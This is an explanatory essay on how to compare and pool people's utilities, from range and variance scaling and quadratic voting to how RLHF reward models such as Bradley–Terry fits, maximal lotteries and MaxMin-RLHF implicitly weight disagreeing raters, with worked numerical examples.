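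The second argument is about how much a person gains, by their own standards, from a tiny increase in their weight. Equal variance makes this gain the same for everyone, if the utilities used to measure it have been rescaled in the same way. Both arguments are about sharing influence fairly, and neither is a reason to believe that two people whose utilities have the same variance care equally about the outcome.

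The two methods pick different winners for our five raters. If a rater's three options have utilities 0, s and 1, the variance is 2(1 − s + s²)/9. The standard deviation is about 0.416 for a majority rater (s = 0.33) and 0.408 for a minority rater (s = 0.5). Dividing each rater's utilities by their standard deviation gives a minority rater about 2% more weight than a majority rater, which changes the winner. In the totals below, each rater's worst option stays at 0, because shifting a rater's scale doesn't affect the gaps between totals.

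| Method | Weight of a majority rater | Weight of a minority rater | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.99 | A |
| Equal variance | 2.40 | 2.45 | 7.21 | 7.28 | B |
| Equal variance, with an exact copy of B on the list | 2.75 | 2.41 | 8.25 | 7.55 | A |

The minority raters get more weight only because their middle option is exactly halfway between the other two, which is not evidence of how much they care. In the last row, adding an exact copy of B makes B lose, because the copy reduces the variance of the majority's utilities and increases that of the minority's. Range scaling is unaffected by exact copies but is vulnerable to extreme options such as D. Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every normalisation that respects unanimity and has no dictator depends on irrelevant options and can be manipulated by lying.

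### Just-noticeable differences

Edgeworth suggested in 1881 that the unit should be the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. An option's utility is then the number of noticeable steps between it and some baseline:

u(x) = number of just-noticeable steps from the baseline to x

Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz applied this idea to preferences in 1952. They assumed that each person can distinguish a limited number of levels of preference, and that moving up one level should count the same for everyone. Under a few other conditions, the group must then add up the levels. Yew-Kwang Ng (1975) and Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa (2019) derived weighted sums from axioms about noticeable differences. Ng still defends the method in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using a barely perceptible increase in happiness as the unit.

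Unlike range scaling, this method lets some people have larger ranges than others, and a researcher could in principle measure the steps. It also doesn't depend on which options are on the list. But it gives more weight to people who notice finer differences. Suppose a professional wine taster can distinguish 20 levels between the worst and best wines at a dinner, and another guest can distinguish four. The taster's range counts five times as much, even if the other guest would enjoy a good wine just as much.

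Ng's approach is most plausible for pleasure, since a difference that nobody can feel seems not to matter. It is harder to apply to raters of chatbot answers. An experienced editor may notice dozens of small differences in style while caring little about any of them, and another rater may notice only that one answer contains dangerous advice. Models fitted to raters' choices can use a related unit, because the randomness of a person's choices is evidence of how finely they distinguish the options.

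### Money and budgets of votes

We could also measure the strength of a preference by how much someone would pay to satisfy it. For small sums, the amount Ana would pay to get A instead of B is approximately

[u(A) − u(B)] / (utility to Ana of an extra pound)

We could measure preferences by what people would pay, since money has the same unit for everyone and purchases often reveal these amounts. But, as with the compensation test, a rich person's preferences would count for more because an extra pound matters less to them. To correct for this, we would need to know how much each person values an extra pound in a common unit of utility, which is the unit we were looking for.

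In quadratic voting, which Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl analysed for payments in money, casting v votes on an issue costs v². Some versions instead give every voter the same number of credits to spend across several issues, which removes the effect of wealth. If every vote cost one credit, voters would do best to spend all their credits on the issue they cared about most. They do better to spread their votes when each additional vote on an issue costs more than the last.

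Suppose Ana has 100 credits and two issues to vote on, a bus stop and a library. The bus stop matters to her by 4 units and the library by 3. If she thinks an extra vote is equally likely to change either result, her best choice is to cast 8 votes on the bus stop and 6 on the library, which costs 64 + 36 = 100 credits. Her votes are in the same ratio as her stakes. In general, a voter with stakes d₁, d₂ and so on, and a budget of K credits, casts

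votes on issue k = √K × dₖ / √(d₁² + d₂² + …)

The votes therefore show how strongly Ana feels about one issue compared with another, but not how strongly she feels compared with anyone else. If Ben's stakes are 40 and 30, he casts 8 and 6 votes, as Ana does. Cal cares about the bus stop as much as Ana does but is indifferent about the library, so he casts 10 votes on the bus stop while she casts 8.

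An equal vote budget has much in common with equal variance, because the squares of each person's votes add up to the same total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe equal say as giving each theory the same amount of credit to spend on moving away from indifference. An equal budget may well be a fair way to share influence, but someone who cares deeply about everything on the ballot gets no more votes than someone who hardly cares about any of it.

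### Multiplying utilities

Multiplying utilities instead of adding them avoids the need for a common unit, but requires a meaningful zero for each person. Nash's bargaining solution chooses the option with the largest value of

(u₁ − z₁) × (u₂ − z₂) × … × (uₙ − zₙ)

where z is each person's utility if they fail to agree.

Suppose our five raters get no bus stop if they can't agree, and each considers this worse than their worst site by half the gap between their worst and best sites. We set each rater's zero at having no stop. With the majority's B at 0.33 on the original 0-to-1 scale, each majority rater now gets 1.5 from A and 0.83 from B, while each minority rater gets 0.5 from A and 1.5 from B. Moving from A to B multiplies the minority's part of the product by 3 × 3 = 9 and divides the majority's part by about 5.9, so B wins.

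Suppose the minority raters depend on the bus and rate having no stop ten ranges below their worst site. Measured from having no stop, A is now worth 10 to each of them and B is worth 11, so moving from A to B multiplies their part of the product by only 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. A wins, although the minority still prefer B to A by just as much. They lose influence because they have more to fear from a failure to agree. The product may predict negotiations well, but it is a poor measure of how strongly people prefer one site to another.

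### When we know the weights only roughly

Each of these methods gives a precise answer by assuming something we may have little reason to believe. Sen's partial comparability needs only limits on the weights. It ranks A above B if

w₁[u₁(A) − u₁(B)] + … + wₙ[uₙ(A) − uₙ(B)]

is positive for every set of weights within those limits. If we allow only one set of weights, we get a complete utilitarian ranking. If we allow all positive weights, we can rank two options only when nobody disagrees about them. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes this middle ground as a compromise between models that assume exact comparisons and models that allow none.

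Suppose we are confident that w lies between 0.8 and 1.25. If s = 1/2, B wins anywhere in this range, because it wins whenever w is above 3/4. If the majority instead value B at 0.33, its total lies between 2.59 and 3.49, while A's is 3, so we can't choose between A and B. We can still rule out C, whose total is at most 1.25.

This calculation assumes the raters in each group have the same weight. If each of the five raters' weights could vary separately between 0.8 and 1.25, B would no longer be certain to win when s is 1/2. In the worst case, the three majority raters would each have a weight of 1.25 and lose 1.875 in total from a move to B, while the two minority raters would each have a weight of 0.8 and gain only 1.6 in total. That case becomes very unlikely as groups grow, provided raters' weights are unrelated to their rankings.

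We also need a reason to believe that the limits are right. Range scaling and equal variance both put w close to 1 in the five-rater case. Their agreement is weak evidence, because both methods rule out one person caring more than another about everything on the list. If we applied limits of 0.8 and 1.25 to Pearce's kindergarten, the four children who want one more toy would win at every weight in that range.

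## What do reward models assume about spacing and weight?

In the usual RLHF pipeline, a developer samples several responses to each prompt and asks raters which of two responses they prefer, splitting any longer rankings into pairs. The developer then pools all the raters' pairs and fits a reward model to them. The model's scores are called rewards, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give responses with high rewards.

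The paired comparisons don't record how strongly a rater preferred one option to the other, and the fit usually ignores who the rater was. The spacing between rewards and the weight of each rater therefore come from the formula that links rewards to choices and from the mix of comparisons in the data.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is

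P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change these chances, so the zero point is arbitrary.

To fit the model, the developer looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds to a total called the logistic loss:

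loss = ln(1 + e^−[r(winner) − r(loser)])

A comparison adds 0.31 to the total if the winner's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 if the loser's is higher by 1. Training adjusts the rewards to make the total as small as possible.

The last stage of the pipeline usually includes a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose B's reward is 0.31 higher than A's. If λ is 1, the odds of getting B instead of A rise by about a third. If λ is 0.1, they rise 22-fold. The size of the gaps between rewards therefore matters, as well as the order of the rewards. As Halpern and colleagues point out, errors that look minor in the reward model can become large ones in the chatbot.

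### Why a pooled fit follows the Borda rule

Suppose our five raters compare every pair of options equally often, and the developer can give each option any reward. Raising r(A) slightly changes the total loss in proportion to the wins the model predicts for A minus the wins A really has. At the best fit this difference must be zero, or a small change in r(A) would reduce the loss further. Since 60% of the raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, the rewards must satisfy

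P(A over B) + P(A over C) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

The same condition gives a total of 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. These totals are the options' Borda scores on a different scale.

The rewards must also rank the options in the same order as their Borda scores. Every option faces the same list of opponents if a comparison with itself is included and counted as half a win. An option with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent on that list, and so a higher predicted win rate overall. At the best fit, each option's predicted overall win rate equals its actual one, so the option with the higher reward also has the higher Borda score.

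Ernst Zermelo derived the matching condition in 1929 while developing a way to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to RLHF with raters who disagree.

For the five raters, the fitted rewards are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

| Comparison | Share of raters | Share the model predicts |
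|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although only 40% of the raters prefer B to A. Every rater prefers B to C, which raises B's reward, and the model uses that same reward when it compares B with A.

No set of rewards could match all three shares. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. But the raters' odds are 1.5 for A over B, 1.5 for A over C, and infinite for B over C. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that in such cases the fit finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice shares. The closest model is the one whose probabilities best predict the choices on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears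 in the data.

This averaging lets the developer influence which option wins. If the data contain exactly twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the fitted rewards of A and B are equal. If they contain more than twice as many, A has the higher reward, although no rater's preferences have changed.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that, for the model to fit exactly, the choice shares must look as if the winning response were drawn from one pool and the losing response, independently, from another. A response's reward is then the logarithm of its frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers. A response three times as common among winners as among losers gets a reward of ln 3, or about 1.1, whether people love it or just find it slightly better than the alternatives. Developers can create such data by generating good and bad responses separately, but there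 is no reason to expect this pattern in data pooled from people who disagree.

### How the other responses set the spacing

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a response's Borda score as its average percentile in the raters' own orderings, provided each rater always chooses the response with the higher utility. Like ranks, percentiles match differences in utility only if the responses are spread evenly along each rater's utility scale.

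Percentiles also depend on which responses the developer samples. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three responses and two equally common types of rater:

| Response | Utility to type 1 | Utility to type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The developer samples the first two responses equally often. If the third makes up 2% of the samples, the fit ranks the second response above the first, which matches the averages. At 4%, the fit ranks the first above the second. More data would not help, because the example already assumes an unlimited amount. The researchers prove the result for direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, and note that similar reasoning applies to RLHF.

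### Consistency and strength

Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula shows how it turns a rater's choices into a number:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(share of choices for A / share of choices for B)

If we fit the model to one rater who picks A over B 60% of the time, the gap between the scores of A and B is ln(60/40), or 0.41. For a rater who picks A 95% of the time, it is ln(95/5), or 2.94. If we treat these gaps as differences in utility, the second rater's preference for A is about seven times as strong as the first's.

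But the second rater may simply be more careful. Let β be a rater's choice consistency, meaning how reliably they pick the option with the higher utility. Then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β[u(A) − u(B)])

The rater's choices reveal only the product of β and the utility gap. Any of these three raters could be behind the data:

| Rater | β | Utility gap | Product | Picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a mild preference | 7.3 | 0.41 | 2.94 | 95% |
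| Typical, with a strong preference | 1 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 95% |
| Distracted, with the same strong preference | 0.14 | 2.94 | 0.41 | 60% |

The standard formula has no β, which amounts to setting it to 1 for every rater. Random error then becomes the common unit, since a gap of 1 is the difference at which a rater chooses the better option 73% of the time. Like the just-noticeable difference, this unit favours raters who make finer distinctions between options.

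Economists who study how people choose between products or travel routes have known about this problem for decades, and call β the scale parameter. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere showed in 1993 that a model can produce different coefficients for two groups just because one group's choices are noisier. Researchers can estimate the ratio of the two groups' scales only by assuming that the groups have the same tastes. Raters who rank options in different orders clearly don't meet that assumption.

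Stephane Hess and Kenneth Train extended the point in 2017 to models in which every person has their own coefficients. If some people's coefficients are all larger than other people's, these models can't separate differences in scale from other reasons why the coefficients rise and fall together. This matters little when economists want to know how much someone would pay to save ten minutes of travel, because that amount is a ratio of two coefficients and β cancels. For the same reason, β also cancels in the spacing s, but not in the weight w.

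A pooled fit also gives consistent raters more influence, but it averages choice shares instead of utility gaps. A rater who picks A 95% of the time contributes 0.95 of a vote for A and 0.05 against, or 0.9 net. A rater who picks A 60% of the time contributes 0.2 net. The first rater has 4.5 times as much influence as the second, instead of the seven times that averaging utility gaps would give. A rater who always picks A contributes one vote, however strongly they prefer it.

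Preference strength therefore affects a pooled fit only by making raters' choices more consistent. When β times the utility gap is small, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, and the chance of choosing A is roughly 1/2 + β[u(A) − u(B)]/4. If all raters have the same β, an option's win rate then rises and falls with its average utility. When raters are very consistent, the utility gaps fall on the flat ends of the curve, and the fit just counts votes. In the example from Shirali and colleagues, if the developer samples all three responses equally often, the fit ranks the first response above the second. Halving β for everyone makes the raters less reliable, and this makes the ranking more accurate by moving the second response, which has the higher average utility, ahead of the first.

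Unanimity causes the opposite problem. All five raters would choose B over C every time, so if the data contained only comparisons of those two, a larger gap between their rewards would always reduce the loss. The gap would grow without limit even if everyone found the two options nearly equal. Developers can stop this by penalising large rewards or ending training early, but the size of the gap then depends on the strength of the penalty or the length of training.

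### Why pooled comparisons don't reveal average utility

Two groups of raters can produce the same pooled data even when the option with the higher average utility differs between them. Suppose three raters, all with β = 1, each pick A over B 55% of the time. Each has a utility gap of 0.2 in favour of A, so A has the higher average. In another group, also with β = 1, two raters pick A 80% of the time and the third picks A 5% of the time. The pooled share is again 55%, but the utility gaps are 1.39, 1.39 and −2.94, so B has the higher average. If nobody records who made each choice, it is impossible to distinguish these groups, however much data there is.

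Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from raters' pooled comparisons when raters choose without error. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to noisy raters. In part of their argument, they multiply a group of raters' utilities by 100, shrink the group to 1% of the population, and make everyone else indifferent. The average utilities stay the same, but nearly all the comparisons become coin flips.

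Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a pooled fit still gets the order right if the raters' departures from the average utility are independent across options and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. These conditions are plausible when raters differ through many small quirks of taste, but much less so when an option matters a great deal to one group and hardly at all to another.

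Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. If 80% of users each lose 1 unit of utility from seeing this information and the other 20% each gain 20, average utility rises by 3.2 units. But the information wins only 20% of comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and they don't conclude that stronger preferences should always count for more.

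The error can also favour bland answers. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of rater judging summaries. The first gives a long summary 4 units of utility, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. The second swaps the values for long and short, and the third gives the medium summary 1 and the others 0. The long and short summaries average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, yet the medium summary gets the highest reward. It beats each of the others only 50.3% of the time, so its reward is about 0.013 higher, which would hardly affect the chatbot unless λ were also very small.

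Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models trained on a real dataset from Anthropic, in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The test prompts were designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and each prompt came with one safe and one harmful response.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
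|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model must trade helpfulness against harm, but the comparisons don't record how serious each harm is. The researchers' alternative estimates a range of possible utilities for each response and scores the response by the low end of that range. With one version of this method, the model scored the harmful response higher on 13.4% of the prompts and agreed with raters on helpfulness 66.2% of the time. Scoring by the low end gives extra weight to the least favourable judgement, which seems sensible for dangerous requests but is an additional value judgement.

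Recording who made each comparison helps with only part of the problem. Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can learn the average utility if every type of rater gives feedback on every pair. But their model uses the same choice curve for all types, which assumes all types are equally consistent. If one type chose more carefully than the others, the method would overstate how much raters of that type care.

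### Raters who label more count more

The logistic loss adds up comparisons, so a rater who makes 1,000 has ten times the weight of a rater who makes 100. In our five-rater case, if everyone covers all the pairs evenly, w becomes the number of comparisons each minority rater makes for every one a majority rater makes. B has the highest reward if w is above 3/4. If each majority rater makes 100 comparisons and each minority rater makes 70, A has the highest reward, even though the developer may have assigned the comparisons according to who was available that week.

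Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe these weights more exactly. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, and that it chooses between two options with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Under these conditions, each person's expected utility is the same as if, for each question, a rater drawn at random from those who had labelled it made the choice.

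The five raters show why. If we pick a rater at random for each of the three pairs and take the option that rater prefers, we choose A an average of 1.2 times, B 1.4 times and C 0.4 times. The fitted model chooses B over A and C over B more often than this procedure does, but its totals for the three options are the same. Each rater's expected total utility is therefore the same under both procedures, whatever their utilities are. This equivalence fails if the chatbot always gives the response with the highest reward, and training with a small λ pushes it in that direction.

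If raters always choose what they prefer, following a randomly chosen rater gives each person influence in proportion to their share of the labelling, regardless of how strong their preferences are. If they choose with some error, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a rater can gain influence by picking the same side more consistently, as if their preferences were stronger than they are. A developer who treats consistency as a sign of strength therefore rewards raters for hiding their doubts.

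A developer who knows who made each comparison can also reweight the data. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a suitable weight for each person on each question can make the fit match any weighted average of the raters' utilities, but the developer still has to choose which average.

Some developers collect several judgements on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting a reward model to these majority labels produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in majority votes. Among the five raters, A wins because it beats both other options, but fitting the individual judgements favours B. The majority label also discards the margin, so a vote of three to two counts as much as a unanimous one.

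### What does a fitted magnitude measure?

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person in four datasets. They then calculated how much total utility would be lost by following a random person's choices instead of maximising the total.

| Dataset | What people chose between | How people mainly differed | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients | Magnitude | 15.7% |
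| Community Alignment | Chatbot responses | Direction | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Recipients of donated food | Magnitude | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Groups in danger from a self-driving car | Direction | 41.8% |

In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on whether a feature should count for or against an option, but weighted it differently. In the other two datasets, they often disagreed about the direction as well.

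The differences in magnitude have at least two sources, one of which is real disagreement about trade-offs. Suppose two people both want to send food to recipients who are poor and close by. If one gives poverty twice as much weight as distance and the other does the opposite, they will choose differently in some cases. β has no effect on this disagreement because each person's trade-off is a ratio. This kind of disagreement may help explain why the loss is larger in the food data than among the chatbot raters, who more often disagreed about direction.

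One person's numbers may all be twice as large as another's. We would then expect the two to make the same choice more often than not, but the first person's choices to be more predictable. This may be because the first person cares more about who gets a kidney, or because they were less tired or followed a simple rule that the model could easily capture.

The kidney data contain evidence for the last explanation. Letting each feature's effect follow a curve instead of a straight line improved predictions for 56 of 77 people, so some apparent inconsistency came from people following a more complicated rule. Other inconsistency was real, since people who saw the same question again changed their answer 6.9% of the time. We can't tell why a person's numbers are small even from these reversals, because someone who barely cares will also change their answer often.

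The fitting method also affects the numbers. When a straight-line rule perfectly predicts someone's choices, their numbers would otherwise grow without limit, so Wojtowicz and colleagues add a penalty for large values. The same penalty affects a person's numbers more if they answer 20 questions than if they answer 400.

Within one person's data, a larger fitted gap is reasonable evidence of a stronger preference, provided the person was about equally careful throughout. A larger gap for one person than for another is evidence of a stronger preference only if we have independent reason to think they were equally consistent and the model suits them equally well. The losses in the table depend on the same assumptions, because the researchers calculated them from the fitted numbers.

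### When the rewards share features

In practice, a reward model has to score responses that no rater has judged, so it calculates rewards from features that many responses share and can't set each response's reward independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, a Bradley–Terry fit can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second.

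An error in spacing can cause this, as an example based on their proof shows. Suppose 60% of raters value a response at its first feature plus three times its second, while the other 40% want as little of the first feature as possible.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Utility to majority | Utility to minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

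The majority rank P over Q over R, and the minority rank them in exactly the reverse order. The best fit therefore puts Q halfway between P and R, although the majority place it four-fifths of the way from R to P. With these features, Q can be halfway only if the second feature has no effect on the reward.

Now add a near-copy of each response. The copies of P and Q have 0.01 less of the first feature. The copy of R has 0.01 less of the first feature and 0.005 more of the second, so every rater slightly prefers it to R. The fit hardly changes, and it still gives the first feature a positive weight and the second a weight close to zero. The copy of R therefore gets a lower reward than R, even though every rater prefers the copy.

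The theorem covers a broad family of loss functions, so replacing the logistic loss with another common one would not solve the problem. Fitting to majority labels can also violate unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues therefore propose a version of the Copeland rule that considers only rankings that the features allow and that respect every unanimous preference. They present their results as theoretical. Large reward models can adjust their features during training, which gives them more freedom than the theorem assumes, and it is unclear how often their rankings violate unanimous preferences.

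### Can sparse labelling restore majority rule?

RLHF works well even though it breaks many of the conditions that social choice theorists care about. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is because of how companies collect data. Labelling is expensive, so usually only one rater judges each pair, which gives every pair a clear winner. If each response can have its own reward, the rewards then rank responses by the number of pairs they win. A response that beats all the others gets the highest reward, and if the labels form a complete ranking, the rewards put the responses in the same order.

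Xiao and colleagues call this success "largely incidental", because it results from saving money on labels. They recommend fitting to majority labels when several raters judge each pair. They also show that using one rater per pair can still violate unanimous preferences. If the labels form a cycle, all the responses in it get the same reward, even though the only rater of each compared pair preferred one response to the other.

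With one rater per pair, however, the "majority" on each pair is a single person. Suppose a developer draws one of our five raters at random for each pair. A has a 60% chance of beating B and the same chance of beating C, while B always beats C. B then gets the highest reward 40% of the time and A only 36%, even though A would beat both of the others in a vote of all five raters. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three options tie. If the same disagreement arises on thousands of similar prompts, a reward model that shares features between them will probably average the individual labels, which would bring its rewards back towards Borda scores.

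## Do other pooling methods avoid the comparison?

A single reward model has to put every response on one scale, even when raters disagree. Developers can instead work from majority votes, keep a separate reward for each group, or give each person their own chatbot. Some of these methods need no assumption about how far apart a rater's ranked responses are, but whenever people who disagree must share one verdict, the method still determines how much each person's preferences count.

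### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or mixture of options would beat it on average in a majority vote. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965. The method uses only majority margins, meaning the share of raters who prefer one option to another minus the share who prefer the reverse.

If one option beats each of the others, the lottery gives it all the probability. Among our five raters, A beats both B and C by three to two, so the lottery always picks A, while a reward model fitted to the same raters ranks B highest. The lottery mixes options when majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, as they do when 40% of raters rank A over B over C, 35% rank B over C over A, and 25% rank C over A over B.

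| Comparison | Share in favour | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 30 points |
| B over C | 75% | 50 points |
| C over A | 60% | 20 points |

In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 50%, B gets 20% and C gets 30%. With these probabilities, the lottery's average margin against each option is 0. Against B, for example, the lottery picks A half the time, which wins by 30 points, and C 30% of the time, which loses by 50, so the average margin is 0.5 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 0.

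The lottery picks B least often, but a reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would rank B highest, since B wins 55% of its comparisons, A 52.5% and C 42.5%.

No value of s describes how the lottery treats a rater's options, because it counts a preference for A over B, for B over C, or for A over C as one vote each. On any utility scale, the gap between A and C equals the other two gaps combined. The lottery still needs a weight for each rater, however. If we count each rater in the 25% group twice, the probabilities change to 20% for A, 36% for B and 44% for C. Among the five raters, B replaces A once each minority rater counts more than 1.5 times as much as each majority rater.

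With only two options, a maximal lottery is a majority vote. In the college example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, it would always select the response that leaves out Pell Grants, because 80% of users slightly prefer not to read about them, however much the other 20% would benefit.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to chatbots. The developer trains a model to predict what share of raters would prefer one response to another, but doesn't convert these predictions into a score for each response. The chatbot then competes with a rival chatbot to produce the response that more raters would prefer. The developer aims for an equilibrium, in which neither chatbot could do better by changing its own behaviour.

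*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that the solution to this game is a maximal lottery over responses. The proof defines the share of raters as the chance that a person drawn uniformly from society prefers one response to the other, which gives each person equal weight. In practice, raters who label more count for more unless the developer adjusts for who made each comparison.

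Developers can't list every possible response and calculate the lottery directly, so they train the chatbot against opponents built from its earlier versions, as Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey. Developers also penalise both players for moving away from the original chatbot, which makes the equilibrium unique but no longer exactly the same as the maximal lottery.

Nash learning is less vulnerable to duplicates than a pooled reward model. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the total probability that a maximal lottery gives to that response and its copies. Near-copies can still affect the lottery, however small the differences. Nash learning also has a strong worst-case guarantee for average utility, but it can't identify which of two groups with the same margins has the stronger preferences.

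### Protecting the worst-off group

A minority that loses every majority vote may prefer a rule that gives priority to whoever is worst off. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts raters into groups and fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each. If the groups aren't known, it assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits the models, and repeats. At each step of training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that reward.

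They tested this on Tulu2-7B, a small language model. GPT-4 simulated the users and judged how often each group would prefer the new chatbot's answers to the original's. With a single reward model and ten majority users for every minority user, the minority's win rate was 45% to 46% across three datasets. Under the max-min method it was 56% to 60%.

Part of that improvement probably came from more balanced data, because the researchers sorted users into groups using equal numbers from each side. Compared with a single reward model trained on equal numbers, the max-min method raised one group's win rate by 1 to 2 points and the other's by 2 to 8, in a test with only 50 prompts. In an earlier test with film reviews, one group wanted positive text and the other wanted short text. A review can easily be both, so that test didn't require the method to choose between the groups.

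When the groups conflict, the max-min rule has to compare their utility levels. Suppose option x gives the two groups rewards of 4 and 1, and option y gives them 2 and 3.

| First group's scale | Rewards from x | Rewards from y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 and 1 | 2 and 3 | y |
| Divided by four | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 3 | x |
| Lowered by two | 2 and 1 | 0 and 3 | x |

Neither change affects which option either group prefers, but each reverses the choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, dividing the first group's rewards by four does make its members' predicted choices less consistent, with the share choosing x falling from 88% to 62%. The data could therefore rule out one of the two scales if we assumed that both groups were equally consistent.

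Subtracting two changes no prediction, because Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) also notes. Since raters compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. The max-min rule depends on these zeros, which may come from details such as how the developer initialised each reward model.

A developer could set each group's zero at its reward from the original chatbot and help whichever group has gained least. This would compare gains instead of levels, but the gains would still need a common unit. It would also ignore any advantage a group had at the start.

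Suppose we treat the majority and minority of our five raters as groups and rescale every rater's utilities to run from 0 to 1. The lowest utility is then 0 under A, s under B and 0 under C, so max-min picks B whenever s is above 0. It would also pick B if the minority were two people and the majority were 3,000. But if the minority were better off with their worst site than the majority with their best, max-min would pick A. The rule therefore ignores group size but depends heavily on how we compare the groups' utility levels.

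### Between the average and the minimum

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe a family of rules that runs from the average to the minimum. If r₁ to rₙ are the raters' rewards for a response, the pooled reward is

(1/α) × ln[(e^αr₁ + … + e^αrₙ) / n]

This approaches the plain average as α approaches 0, and the lowest reward as α becomes more negative. In our example, x and y both average 2.5, so the plain average ties them, but any negative α favours y because its rewards are more equal.

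For any α other than 0, the arbitrary zeros affect the raters' weights. If α is −1, lowering the first group's rewards by two multiplies its term by e², or about 7.4, and x wins. The plain average avoids this problem because it needs only a common unit.

Park and colleagues also consider raters who report probabilities instead of making a single choice. They prove that pooling these probabilities can be equivalent to pooling rewards, but they assume that all raters' rewards have the same lower bound, which makes the raters' reward levels comparable.

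Protecting the lowest score can also encourage exaggeration. In an example from Park and colleagues, one rater gives the first of two answers 60% and everyone else gives it 20%. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales the two to add up to 100%. If everyone is honest, the lowest probabilities are 20% and 40%, so the first answer ends up with 33%. But if the lone rater reports about 87% for the first answer and 13% for the second, the first ends up with the 60% that rater wanted, however many others disagree. Park and colleagues propose a mechanism that makes honest reporting each rater's best strategy.

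### When personalisation removes the conflict

If Ana and Ben want different answers, the developer can often give each the answer they prefer. Training a separate reward model for every user would take more data than most users provide. Park and colleagues therefore learn a set of features from everybody's comparisons and estimate how much each person cares about each feature. They also propose sorting users into clusters and training one chatbot per cluster, but the developer must still pool the preferences of people who disagree within a cluster.

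With a fully personal reward model, nobody has to compare Ana's preferences with Ben's. Multiplying all her rewards by ten would not change which answer ranks highest for her, although training would then move her chatbot further from its original behaviour. The conflict disappears if the answers she receives affect only her and nobody else minds what she sees.

The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls a preference "nosy" if it concerns what happens to other people. Someone who doesn't want anybody to get instructions for building a bomb won't be satisfied if only their own chatbot refuses to provide them. Preferences about privacy, fairness and deception can be nosy too.

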